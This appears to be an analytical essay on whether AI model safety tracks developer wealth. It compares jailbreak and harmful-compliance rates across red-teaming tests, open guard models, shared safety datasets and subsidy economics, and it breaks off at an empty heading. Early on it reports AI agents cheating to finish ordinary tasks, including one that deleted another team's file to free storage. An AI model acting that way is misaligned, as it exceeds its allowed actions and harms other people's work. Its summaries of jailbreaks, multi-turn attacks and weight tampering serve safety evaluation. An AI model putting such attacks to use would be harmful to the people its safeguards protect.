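Google has since released newer models. Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December, and it covers several models from November. Attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. For biological weapons, the figures were 6.2% and 2.9%. OpenAI's model still did better, but the tracker and the leaderboard use different attacks and scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much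 Google has improved.

Comparing models from the same company is just as informative. Gray Swan also measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a case in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google made all three Gemini models, so its wealth can't explain why they differ so much. Its spending on each model might, since Flash models are its cheaper line, but neither source reports that spending.

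### Results for smaller developers

A comparison of four giant companies can't show what happens to a developer with little money. In December, Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, published a ranking of 15 open-weight models, some from much smaller companies. According to ifeng's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests about cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from real conversations. It gave each model every request five times, with software tools to act on it but no internet connection.

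On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American startup Thinking Machines, complied least often, at 3.6%, followed by Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied most often, at 44.2%. If a request counts as answered when the model complied in any of the five runs, the average rises to 28.8% and M3.1 Flash's figure to 68.3%. Arena describes the ranking as a preview. Another model scored the responses, and no person pressed the models further.

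Gray Swan's November contest tested 24 models, some with open weights and some with closed weights. Attempts to break OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra succeeded 0.3% of the time, the lowest rate in the contest. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, 11.4%, although NVIDIA is one of the richest companies in the world.

In an older study, too, richer developers' models were not consistently safer. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025), from the network-equipment company Cisco, which also sells AI security products, tested open-weight models with attacks spread over several messages. These attacks succeeded 26% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, which was two to ten times the rate for single messages. According to Cisco's summary, Google's Gemma-3-1B had the lowest rate and Mistral's Large 2 the highest. Mistral is much smaller than Google, which fits the idea that larger budgets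 make models safer. But models from Meta and Alibaba, which have far more money than Mistral, showed similar increases between single messages and longer conversations. The success rate rose by about 70 percentage points for Mistral's model and one of Meta's, and by 73 for one of Alibaba's. Gemma-3-1B also has only a billion parameters, so some of its apparent safety may come from being too weak to follow a long conversation.

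Neuwinger and colleagues ran multilingual tests on models of nearly equal size from three developers. Before any extra training, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer harmful requests than the non-profit Allen Institute's Olmo-3-7B but more than the publicly funded Apertus 1.5. Meta, the richest of the three developers, therefore ranked between the two that depend on grants and public money. Apertus also refused far more harmless requests than the other two models.

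| Test | Developer | Resources | Model | Harmful requests answered or attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Thinking Machines | Well-funded startup | Inkling 2 Small | 3.6% |
| Arena | Moonshot AI | AI company, much smaller than Google | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.4% |
| Arena | MiniMax | AI company, much smaller than Google | M3.1 Flash | 44.2% |
| Gray Swan | OpenAI | Among the best-funded AI laboratories | GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.3% |
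| Gray Swan | NVIDIA | One of the world's richest companies | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 11.4% |
| Cisco | Google | One of the world's richest companies | Gemma-3-1B | 26% |
| Cisco | Mistral | AI company, much smaller than Google | Large 2 | 93% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Swiss public consortium | Public money and supercomputers | Apertus 1.5 8B | 2.3% |
| Neuwinger and colleagues | Meta | One of the world's richest companies | Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% |
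| Neuwinger and colleagues | Allen Institute for AI | Non-profit | Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% |

Only rows from the same test are comparable. None of the four tests reports safety spending for any of these models, and the broader estimates by Hovde and Lambert don't separate safety from other spending.

The table also leaves out the deployers that matter most to this question, because the tests cover only models that attracted enough attention. A retailer's customised chatbot doesn't appear in any of the rankings, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that it could be much less safe than the model it came from.

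### Whether safety just follows capability

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, gave Anthropic's best model 58 points for general capability, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. The makers of these models rank in a similar order on the safety tests.

This resemblance could arise even if developers with more money spent nothing extra on safety. They can train more capable models, which may be better at recognizing disguised requests. Canale cites an earlier finding that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability and with the computing used in training. Scores on such benchmarks would tend to rise with a developer's budget.

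Later evidence suggests that capability explains little of a model's resistance to jailbreaks. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, plotted results from a public red-teaming contest against scores on a difficult science test. The more capable models did slightly better, but the $R^2$ was 0.097, so capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The square root of that figure gives a correlation of about 0.31. If wealth affected robustness only by buying capability, and the relationships were roughly linear, then

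$$\text{corr}(\text{wealth}, \text{robustness}) = \text{corr}(\text{wealth}, \text{capability}) \times 0.31$$

Even if capability followed wealth perfectly, the correlation between wealth and robustness could not exceed 0.31.

Davies attributes most of the recent improvement to targeted work, such as extra training and separate classifiers. The institute's team broke one model in about ten minutes, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. These times somewhat exaggerate the change, because the team already knew the attack that worked on the older model, and Davies calls time a rough measure. Even so, the team has broken every model it has tried.

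Greater capability may improve safety more once someone has paid for safety training. In 2022 experiments by Ganguli and colleagues, models with preference training became harder to red-team as they grew from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, while models without it showed no such trend. More recent results are mixed. *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, which covers reasoning models from leading providers, found that better reasoning did not necessarily bring better safety or robustness. Canale also cites a study of 34 models in radiology, in which accuracy and safety often diverged, mostly because of how people configured the models.

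### Weights, screening, priorities and rules

Many comparisons of open and closed models test the closed models behind a filter and the open models without one. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. The company tests closed models through their makers' services, with whatever screening the makers apply. It runs open-weight models itself, without safety classifiers.

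Comparing models without adding a filter to the open one is a sensible way to find out what a determined attacker could get from each, but it is less useful to a deployer that plans to put a guard model in front of an open model. Sharma and colleagues' screening made Claude refuse far more disguised requests, with no change to the underlying model. If a comparison leaves out the open model's filter, readers could easily mistake such a difference for better safety training.

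*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in Gray Swan's tracker too. People who hold the weights can also tamper with them. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Tampering matters a great deal to the public, but less to a small deployer choosing a model for its chatbot, because its customers can type whatever they like but can't alter the weights on its server.

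FAR.AI's leaderboard and Arena's ranking avoid much of this problem, because the leaderboard covers only closed models and the ranking only open ones. Both still show large differences between models. Screening varies among the leaderboard's four closed models, so its results can't show how much of a model's safety comes from training and how much from screening.

Company priorities explain some of the remaining differences in safety. Davies's team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm, which Davies attributes to companies' decision to concentrate on a few dangers. SpaceXAI seems to have made a similar choice. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-made jailbreaks that worked for biology fell from ten to none, while the number for each other threat stayed about the same or rose. A company that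 can prevent jailbreaks in one area could presumably do more to prevent them in others if it thought the effort worthwhile.

Cisco infers from the pattern of test results on open-weight models that Meta and Alibaba concentrated on capability and left deployers to add more safety measures, while Google and OpenAI were more cautious. It does not rely on anything the companies disclosed about their budgets. If Cisco is right, even a rich developer may leave each small deployer to pay for safety work that the developer could have done once, or to go without it.

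National rules also matter. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight AI, found that safety practices differed widely between countries and between developers. TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai published no safety framework for its GLM-5.2 model. It also cites Graham Webster of Stanford, who notes that China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A Chinese developer could therefore spend heavily on complying with the law and improve little on tests about weapons or hacking. But results also differ between developers under the same national rules. In China, MiniMax's model complied five times as often as Moonshot's, and the American companies OpenAI and NVIDIA were at opposite ends of Gray Swan's contest.

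### Lack of means or lack of priority

Small developers plausibly lag because they lack the resources. The best safeguards in FAR.AI's tests came from companies that could keep specialists working on them for more than a year, test the results and start again. Anthropic also invited hundreds of outsiders to attack its screening, which few startups could do. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that did best in Gray Swan's test of cheating.

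Money could be necessary for safety without being sufficient, so the failures of rich companies don't rule out that safety depends on budget. A study of millionaires would find little connection between income and hunger, but that wouldn't mean poor people have enough to eat. Likewise, even if FAR.AI's leaderboard shows that Google's money did not protect Gemini, it doesn't show that a company with a thousandth of that money could have done any better.

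The case that safety depends more on developers' choices than on their budgets rests partly on smaller developers that did well. Thinking Machines finished first in Arena's ranking, though it is a well-funded startup and far richer than most deployers. The Swiss universities behind Apertus had a supercomputer but used a fairly cheap method, and their model answered few harmful requests. When Neuwinger and colleagues gave Apertus, Llama and Olmo the same additional training, the gap between the safest and least safe of the three fell from 19 percentage points to less than two, though Olmo also began to refuse many more harmless requests.

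In its announcement, FAR.AI takes the strongest position on this side: "Security today is a choice, not a limit of technology." That is persuasive for SpaceXAI and Google, but less so for a team of five, because a published method still needs somebody who can build it, run it and tell whether it works. The companies FAR.AI compares all have such people.

A small deployer may improve safety more by choosing the right model than by any safety work it could buy. In Arena's test, MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied with dangerous requests 12 times as often as Inkling 2 Small. A startup could get that difference by choosing Inkling, without buying any alignment data, though it might give up some speed or ability and could lose part of the benefit if it fine-tuned the model. The ranking is free to read, but few of the developers whom Gao and colleagues interviewed described checking a model's safety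 record before choosing it. This seems to reflect a lack of knowledge or interest more than a lack of money.

On balance, the evidence suggests that choice explains differences in measured safety among large developers better than budget does. There is too little evidence to decide for small developers, because the tests include few of them and almost none of the models they customise for their own use.

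### The experiment that would settle it

Developers could help by publishing what they spend on each model's safety, but those figures alone would not show whether the spending made the models safer. A company that cares about safety will probably spend more on it and also delay launches, hire better people and listen to its critics, any of which could make its models safer. An experiment that assigned safety budgets at random could isolate the effect of spending.

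Banerjee and colleagues held the base models fixed and varied the amount spent on data, but they measured helpfulness instead of safety, and one skilled team did all the work. A fuller experiment would give 32 small teams the same open-weight base model with the same instruction training. Each team would have ten weeks to turn it into a customer-service assistant, under the same rules.

A lottery would give half the teams $40,000 for safety work and the other half $1,000. A second lottery would give half of them ten days with an experienced safety engineer. A third would promise half of them a bonus if their assistant passed a hidden safety test. The lotteries correspond to the three explanations for weak safety work: too little money, too little skill and too little reason to bother. The analysis would fit

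$$Y = a + b_1 M + b_2 S + b_3 R + e$$

where $Y$ is the attack success rate of a team's assistant, $a$ is the average rate for teams that won nothing, and $e$ is the variation that the lotteries don't explain. $M$, $S$ and $R$ equal 1 for teams that won the money, the skilled help or the promised reward, and 0 for the others. If $b_1$ came out at −15 and the other two near zero, the extra money would have cut successful attacks by 15 percentage points, and lack of means would be the best explanation. If only $b_2$ were large, a subsidy for data would mostly go to waste.

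The testers should not know what each team won. They could send each assistant 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones that look harmful, then have people attack it for a fixed number of hours. They should test each assistant with and without its filters, and check how well it still does its job. Without the harmless requests and the check on its job, a team could score well by building an assistant that refuses everything.

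The number of teams depends on how much their results vary. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ points at the usual 5% significance level, each half of the sample needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

teams, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the teams' results. If $\sigma$ and $d$ are both 10 points, $n$ is 16, which is where the total of 32 comes from. The safety budgets would then cost $656,000. A spread of 10 points may be optimistic, though. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same fine-tuning run with a different random seed, the result sometimes changed by as much as 26 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the experiment would need about 126 teams and $2.6 million in safety budgets, plus the engineers, bonuses and testing.

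Testing whether money helps only teams that also have skill would take about four times as many teams again. This may well be the most useful thing to know, because if skill is also needed, a subsidy could pay for engineers as well as data.

In this version, teams would have to return any unspent safety money, but a variant could let them keep it. If teams allowed to keep the money spent only $2,000 of their $40,000 on safety, while teams that had to return it spent it all and built safer assistants, the obstacle would be incentive, not price. The variant would also be closer to real life, where a startup can spend its safety budget on something else.

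## Shared datasets, guard models and tests

The teams in such an experiment wouldn't have to make all their safety data themselves. Companies, universities and governments give away datasets, guard models and tests, and copying them costs almost nothing. A small deployer still has to find out which ones suit its product and adapt whatever doesn't fit.

### What the free datasets contain

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, from April 2022, contains about 170,000 comparisons in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. Its licence allows commercial use. Anthropic also published the attacks that Ganguli's crowdworkers wrote, which cost at least $600,000 to collect. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists HH-RLHF among the training data for Google's ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Meta's Llama Guard.

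The data is now dated, though. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call its quality low because fairly weak models wrote the answers and the checks on annotators were limited. The data is also entirely in English.

PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, records separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, so a developer can tell a safe but useless answer from one that is safe and useful. Its licence forbids commercial use, so a startup can't use it to build a product. WildJailbreak, the Allen Institute's set of 262,000 examples that Li's team tested, does allow commercial use. Models generated the examples, so the set was much cheaper to make than a human-written one of the same size.

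NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference has 40,476 comparisons, under a licence that requires only that users give credit. Three to five people judged each pair, from a pool of more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions. Those labels would cost between $600,000 and $4 million at the $5 to $20 a judgment that Interconnects reports. But Wang and colleagues filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and answers, so a model trained on this dataset would learn very little about when to refuse. NVIDIA used a separate safety dataset of 514,617 examples to train a guard model.

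The largest recent collection of human judgments comes from Meta. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 44% of the comparisons include a written reason for the choice.

Smaller projects start from a particular set of rules. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) describes a project in which experts put questions to several models at once, graded each answer as great, acceptable or unacceptable, and wrote a better answer where necessary. The project plans to release the results. A health service could follow the same procedure with its own rules, even if the project's data were no use to it.

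### Why human preference data is rarely open

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert softens this to "very few" and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, used to train its open Nemotron models, as the best examples. This seems fairer, since NVIDIA published its annotation guidelines along with the HelpSteer3 labels. Meta's dataset is almost six times as large, but Meta released it for research, not as the training data for a particular model.

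Contracts are one reason for the shortage. According to Lambert, vendors' default terms often prohibit buyers from publishing the data they buy. Commercial value is probably another reason, because a laboratory that publishes a $500,000 batch of judgments helps its rivals, and the vendor loses the chance to sell those rivals similar data. Laboratories also keep their instructions to annotators private. OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT, an early assistant model, but later deleted them.

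Privacy makes release even harder because real conversations contain names, addresses and medical details. NVIDIA's team had to screen for personal information before publishing. It also signed an agreement with Mistral so that it could release answers from two of Mistral's models, and it replaced the ChatGPT replies in its source conversations with text from other models. A startup without a lawyer would find it much easier not to release its data.

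### Free guard models

Guard models have become much easier to get. ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* page describes the growth of ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit that launched in February 2025 with $28 million in initial funding. It collects open guard models from several companies and offers free software for handling flagged messages. One tool, Coop, gives reviewers a screen for checking these messages, and another, Osprey, applies automatic rules.

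Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), none of whom sells a guard, compared 33 guards and general-purpose models in *BELLS-O*. Their test of ordinary requests used 1,100 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. The table combines some of their results with what *TRACE* reports about each guard's training data.

| Guard model | Maker | Training examples | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught |
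|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Alibaba | 1.19 million, private | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% |
| WildGuard 7B | Allen Institute for AI | 86,759, public | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | OpenAI | Private | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | NVIDIA | 514,617, public | 87.6% | 0.1% | 87.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | Meta | Private | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Google | 10,500, partly public | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% |

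WildGuard and Qwen3Guard are good evidence that sharing can work. WildGuard, trained on fewer than 87,000 public examples, caught more harmful content than OpenAI's and Meta's guard models, which were trained on private data. Qwen3Guard is free to download and matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at detecting harmful answers for less than a tenth of the running cost, so a rich company that paid for GPT-5.2 to do this job would not have detected them any better.

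But Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, and guards do much worse on harder tests. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it flagged no more than 5% of safe items. At that setting, OpenAI's guard caught 66% of harmful requests and 35% of harmful answers, while Qwen3Guard caught 43% and 66%. In *RealGuard* (2026), Llama Guard 4 caught 64% of harmful requests and 53% of harmful answers. Both papers introduce competing guards, so their tests may not favour the older ones, but the gap between these results and those of Waibl and colleagues is too large to ignore.

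Disguised requests are even harder to detect. Every specialised jailbreak detector in BELLS-O flagged, on average, more than a quarter of the harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. General-purpose models did better. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the attacks and flagged 15.9% of the harmless requests. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b caught 88.2% and flagged 14.7%, at about an eighth of the price, so a small deployer can come close to the best result here too. But it can't download the screening that Sharma's team built for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't offer it separately from its models.

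### How a guard reaches a verdict

Older guards learn their makers' rules from labelled examples and apply the same rules for everyone. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) gives the fixed list of harms for Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, which includes sexual content and false information about voting. Many newer guards instead read a policy that the deployer writes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes one such guard, which comes in versions with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Its Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, modify and deploy it, and TechInformed reports that the smaller version fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

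Suppose the pet-supplies retailer writes this policy: "Flag messages that ask how to harm an animal. Do not flag questions about protecting or treating one." A customer asks how much antifreeze would kill the neighbour's dog. The retailer's software sends the guard the policy and the message together. The guard writes out its reasoning, which might include that the customer wants a lethal dose for an animal, and labels the message as breaking the policy. The software then blocks the message, passes it to staff or just records it.

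The guard should not flag the message from the owner whose dog has licked antifreeze off the garage floor. If it does, the retailer can read its reasoning, find the misunderstanding and reword the policy, without retraining the guard. The reasoning can contain invented material, though, so it is a clue to the mistake but may not fully explain it.

The retailer has to supply the policy because the model comes without a default one, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes. It can start from an existing policy. ROOST collects policies from other organisations, and OpenAI has published a set for products that teenagers use, which deployers can adapt and translate. OpenAI's set doesn't include all of its internal rules.

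OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested this kind of guard by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the guard judged every policy correctly. The smaller version was correct 43.6% of the time and the larger one 46.3%. Under this strict scoring, a guard that judged each of ten policies correctly 92% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right only 43% of the time. A deployer with ten rules should still expect regular mistakes about at least one of them. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better than this kind of guard.

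Mistral's Shieldstral, released in 2026 with 3 billion parameters, is cheaper to run because it writes no reasoning. The deployer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether a message promotes violence. *Shieldstral* (2026) calculates a score from the model's preference for each of the two words:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the model's internal scores for answering "yes" and "no". By default, the guard flags a message when $s$ is above 0.5. Ponak explains in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that a deployer with several rules asks a separate question for each. The model runs on one consumer graphics card, or on an ordinary processor if traffic is light.

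### What the guard's mistakes cost

At the prices in BELLS-O, checking a million requests and a million answers a month with OpenAI's smaller guard would cost about $180. That is about $2,100 a year, close to the $2,200 in the fine-tuner's low budget. Each check also adds about half a second of delay.

False alarms can cost more than that. Suppose that 100 of the startup's million monthly requests are harmful. The guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests in BELLS-O, but with a test that small, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 1.3%. If it were 0.5%, the guard would flag about 5,000 harmless requests a month. Reading them at two minutes each would take 167 hours, or about $8,900 of staff time at the rate in the budgets. Fewer than 2% of the flagged messages would be harmful, so reviewers would probably start to skim. The startup could save the money by blocking every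 flagged message automatically, but thousands of harmless requests would go unanswered each month.

The main model may still refuse a harmful request that the guard misses. If the guard catches 89% of harmful requests, 11 of the 100 get past it each month. A model that answers one harmful request in 100 would answer roughly one of these every nine months. The retailer's fine-tuned model, which might answer 34 to 59 of the 100 without a guard, would still answer four to six a month. If the guard caught only 66%, as in the harder test, the fine-tuned model would answer 12 to 20 a month. These figures assume that the guard and the model fail independently, which is optimistic because the same disguise may get past both.

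A deployer can set the threshold to reflect these costs. If a false alarm costs $C_f$ and a miss costs $C_m$, it should flag a message when the probability of harm is above

$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

Two minutes of review cost about $1.80. If a miss costs $1,000, the startup should review anything with more than a 0.2% chance of being harmful. But this only works if the guard's score matches the actual chance of harm. *Safety-Flag* (2026) found that the confidence of four older guards was off by 8 to 18 percentage points on average. Among these, ShieldGemma flagged 4% of safe items and missed half of the harmful ones, while Aegis flagged 19% and missed 17%. A deployer therefore has to label some messages itself and test the guard on them to choose its threshold.

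### Free tests

The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, free software for running tests. A developer supplies the questions, the way to run the model and a scoring method, and Inspect runs the test. Its MIT licence allows commercial use. The AI Verify Foundation, set up by Singapore's government, offers Project Moonshot, which combines ready-made tests with tools for manual red-teaming.

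MLCommons, an industry consortium, makes a test called AILuminate. The first full version, from December 2024, had about 24,000 prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard. MLCommons kept half of them secret, so developers could practise on one half and be tested on prompts they hadn't seen. The BELLS-O team has also released its software, its test data and a ranking that shows each guard's accuracy, speed and cost.

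These resources save a startup from writing general refusal tests, but none of them contains the retailer's refund rules or a city's housing law. Inspect can run questions about either once somebody has written them and checked the answers, which is most of the work for a small deployer.

### What a thousand deployers save

Once a dataset exists, another organisation can use it without leaving less for anyone else. If making it costs $D$, $N$ deployers use it, and each spends $a$ on adapting it, then

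$$\text{cost per deployer} = \frac{D}{N} + a$$

If 1,000 users split the cost of a $1 million dataset, each pays $1,000 plus $a$, the cost of adapting it. If adapting it takes about as much work as the retailer's repair, $a$ is about $1,900 and the total is $2,900, which is 93% less than the $40,000 for human judgments in the fine-tuner's high budget. If someone else had already paid the $1 million, the deployer would pay only the $1,900, but that leaves open who should fund the dataset.

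Adding users soon makes little difference to the total. With 10,000 users, it falls only to $2,000, because $a$ stays the same. If the dataset is in the wrong language or follows another company's rules, adapting it might take a deployer 30 days of staff time and cost $12,000. ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* says small developers have disproportionate trouble adopting ready-made tools, which may not suit their needs. Sharing removes most of the cost of buying data but not the cost of skilled work, which was already the larger part of the low budgets.

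### Old answers and missing languages

The answers in a shared dataset go out of date. NVIDIA generated the answers in HelpSteer3-Preference with 17 models that were popular in August 2024. A deployer's model in late 2026 will make different mistakes, so the comparisons won't be on-policy for it.

The prompts in a shared dataset stay useful longer than the answers. The Apertus and Egida teams both reused public prompts with new answers. A deployer can also train a reward model on the old comparisons and use it to judge its own model's new answers. Wang and colleagues' best reward models chose the better answer 82% of the time on one benchmark and 74% on another. These figures are little evidence of how well the models judge refusals, since the training data contained almost no unsafe requests.

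Language coverage remains poor. HelpSteer3-Preference has comparisons in 13 languages besides English, but not in Arabic, Hindi or any African language. Meta's comparisons do include Hindi.

The answers can also reflect a narrow range of values. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their choices with the answers of 21 models. The models' English answers reflected values that only 41% of people preferred, and leaned towards secular views and self-expression. Someone grieving might want a reply that draws on their faith, but an annotator can't record that preference if every answer on offer is secular. Hiring annotators from more countries therefore doesn't solve the problem.

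Prompting one model to write four answers that reflected different values raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%, more than drawing answers from all 21 models did. A deployer can do the same and pay only for generating the text, though it still needs local people to choose between the answers. The questions were about everyday subjects such as travel and writing, so this doesn't show that the data makes a model safer.

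### Wrong labels and other people's rules

Mistral's team found that many publicly available safety datasets label harmful messages as harmless, or the reverse. They had an open model check the labels and removed the examples where it disagreed. This fix is cheap, and the results for their guard model, Shieldstral, suggest that it works reasonably well. Most of Shieldstral's 54.1 million training samples came from open datasets, although that total includes the same message many times with different questions.

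The filter also removes cases where the label was right and the checking model was wrong, and these may be the most useful ones. Using several AI checkers wouldn't necessarily help, because they could share a mistake that a group of people would have disagreed about. In *TaP* (2025), AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for people.

Some disagreements aren't errors, because companies and annotators have different standards. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that datasets should include each annotator's judgment, because an average hides the disagreement. NVIDIA has since added individual judgments to an earlier HelpSteer dataset. The results in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) also suggest that standards differ. OpenAI's guard scored 94 out of 100 on one set of answers and 64 on SafeRLHF, while Qwen3Guard scored 92 and about 70. When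 good guards from different companies all score poorly on one dataset, its labels may follow a rule that the guards don't.

Guards that accept a deployer's own policy are meant to solve this. A company that runs a cybersecurity tool can now allow questions that a mental-health service would block. But Ponak warns that such a guard can score well on a test only because its built-in judgment matches the tester's rules, and then fail where the two differ. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with short ones. So a small deployer should write its policy out in full and test the guard on cases where its rules are unusual. For example, the retailer may want its chatbot to discuss rat poison, which a general guard might flag.

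### Leaked tests and better-informed attackers

A free test becomes less useful once its questions get into training data, because a model or guard can score well by memorising them. *Safety-Flag* marks the guards it scored on datasets they had trained on. BELLS-O had a subtler leak. A small Mistral model first scored about 97%, well ahead of every other system, and the team realised that an uncensored Mistral model had written some of the test requests. After they had a different model reword those requests, the score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much.

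Keeping test questions secret protects a public ranking from models trained on them. MLCommons does this with half of its prompts. A small deployer can more simply test models on a few hundred questions from its own customers, which won't be in anyone's training data if it never publishes them.

Attackers can read public datasets too, and anyone who downloads a guard can try messages on it in private until one gets through. FAR.AI's team built its jailbreaks mostly from public techniques, so published attacks remain useful. Waibl and colleagues release their data only to people who apply for access, partly because it contains real harmful answers. They left out attacks tuned to a particular model, so their figures don't show how well a guard would resist someone who had studied it.

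Supporters of open tools reply that defenders learn from the same material and can fix the faults they find. That is more convincing for a company with a security team than for a startup that downloads a guard once and never updates it. Still, the startup's alternative is often no guard at all, which would make attacks even easier. The startup can make attacks harder by keeping its own policy and threshold private and limiting how many blocked messages one user can send.

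## Subsidies, rules and public provision

Someone has to pay for a shared dataset before anyone can download it, and each deployer would rather someone else paid. Governments can fund it instead, or they can require companies to do the work. Which option helps depends on why the work isn't getting done.

### Why nobody pays for a dataset that everybody wants

A published safety dataset is a public good, because any number of deployers can use it and its makers can hardly stop anyone from copying it. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about tests of advanced models. Regulators, business customers and the public all benefit from a good test, but its makers bear the cost and must keep renewing the test as models improve.

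In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good is worth paying for. A community should keep adding to it until the extra benefit to all its users together equals the extra cost:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} MB_i(x) = MC(x)$$

Here $x$ is the size of the dataset, $N$ is the number of users, $MB_i(x)$ is what one more example is worth to user $i$, and $MC(x)$ is what that example costs to make. The formula adds up the benefits because everyone uses the same example. Only one person benefits from a sandwich, so that person's benefit alone has to cover the cost.

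Suppose a vendor makes a dataset in batches of 1,000 examples, at $20 an example, and 100 deployers could all use it. Each batch is worth less than the one before, as in the fine-tuning experiments.

| Batch | Worth to one deployer | Worth to all 100 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $1,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | $500 | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | $250 | $25,000 | $20,000 |
| Fourth | $150 | $15,000 | $20,000 |

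No deployer would buy even the first batch alone, because it would pay $20,000 for a benefit of $1,000. But the first three batches cost $60,000 and are worth $175,000 to the group. If every deployer paid $600, each would get $1,750 of benefit. Each would do better if it paid nothing and the other 99 paid, so a voluntary collection could easily raise nothing.

Sometimes one large company benefits enough from alignment data to pay for everyone's, and NVIDIA and Meta have both released large datasets. But such a company stops paying when more data would no longer benefit it enough, which may be long before anyone has written examples in Yoruba. A vendor could also sell access, but any price high enough to cover its costs would exclude some deployers that it could have served at no extra cost.

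*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that governments must fund certified datasets and standard evaluation tools because companies will otherwise keep such data private. But if raising a dollar in tax costs the economy $1.30, the third batch really costs $26,000, and the government should stop after two. The government also has to guess what the data is worth, and deployers have an incentive to exaggerate its value because they won't be paying for it.

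### Harm to people outside the deal

The 100 deployers in this example would all gain from the data, but a deployer can also underspend because the gains go to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of AI-made intimate images, where the harm falls on the victims and not on the maker of the system.

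The pet-supplies retailer's fine-tuned chatbot needs about $1,900 of repairs. Suppose the repairs would prevent $500 of losses to the retailer and $10,000 of harm to its customers and their neighbours. Society would gain $8,600, but the retailer would lose $1,400, so it would not make the repairs, however rich it is. A free dataset would barely change this, because nearly all of the $1,900 is staff time. The retailer needs an incentive to prevent the $10,000 of harm, or an order to make the repairs.

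Harm to outsiders also changes how much data a government should fund, because the table includes only deployers' gains. If the fourth batch would also prevent $10,000 of harm to other people, its total value would be $25,000 and the government should pay for it.

### When two companies make one model

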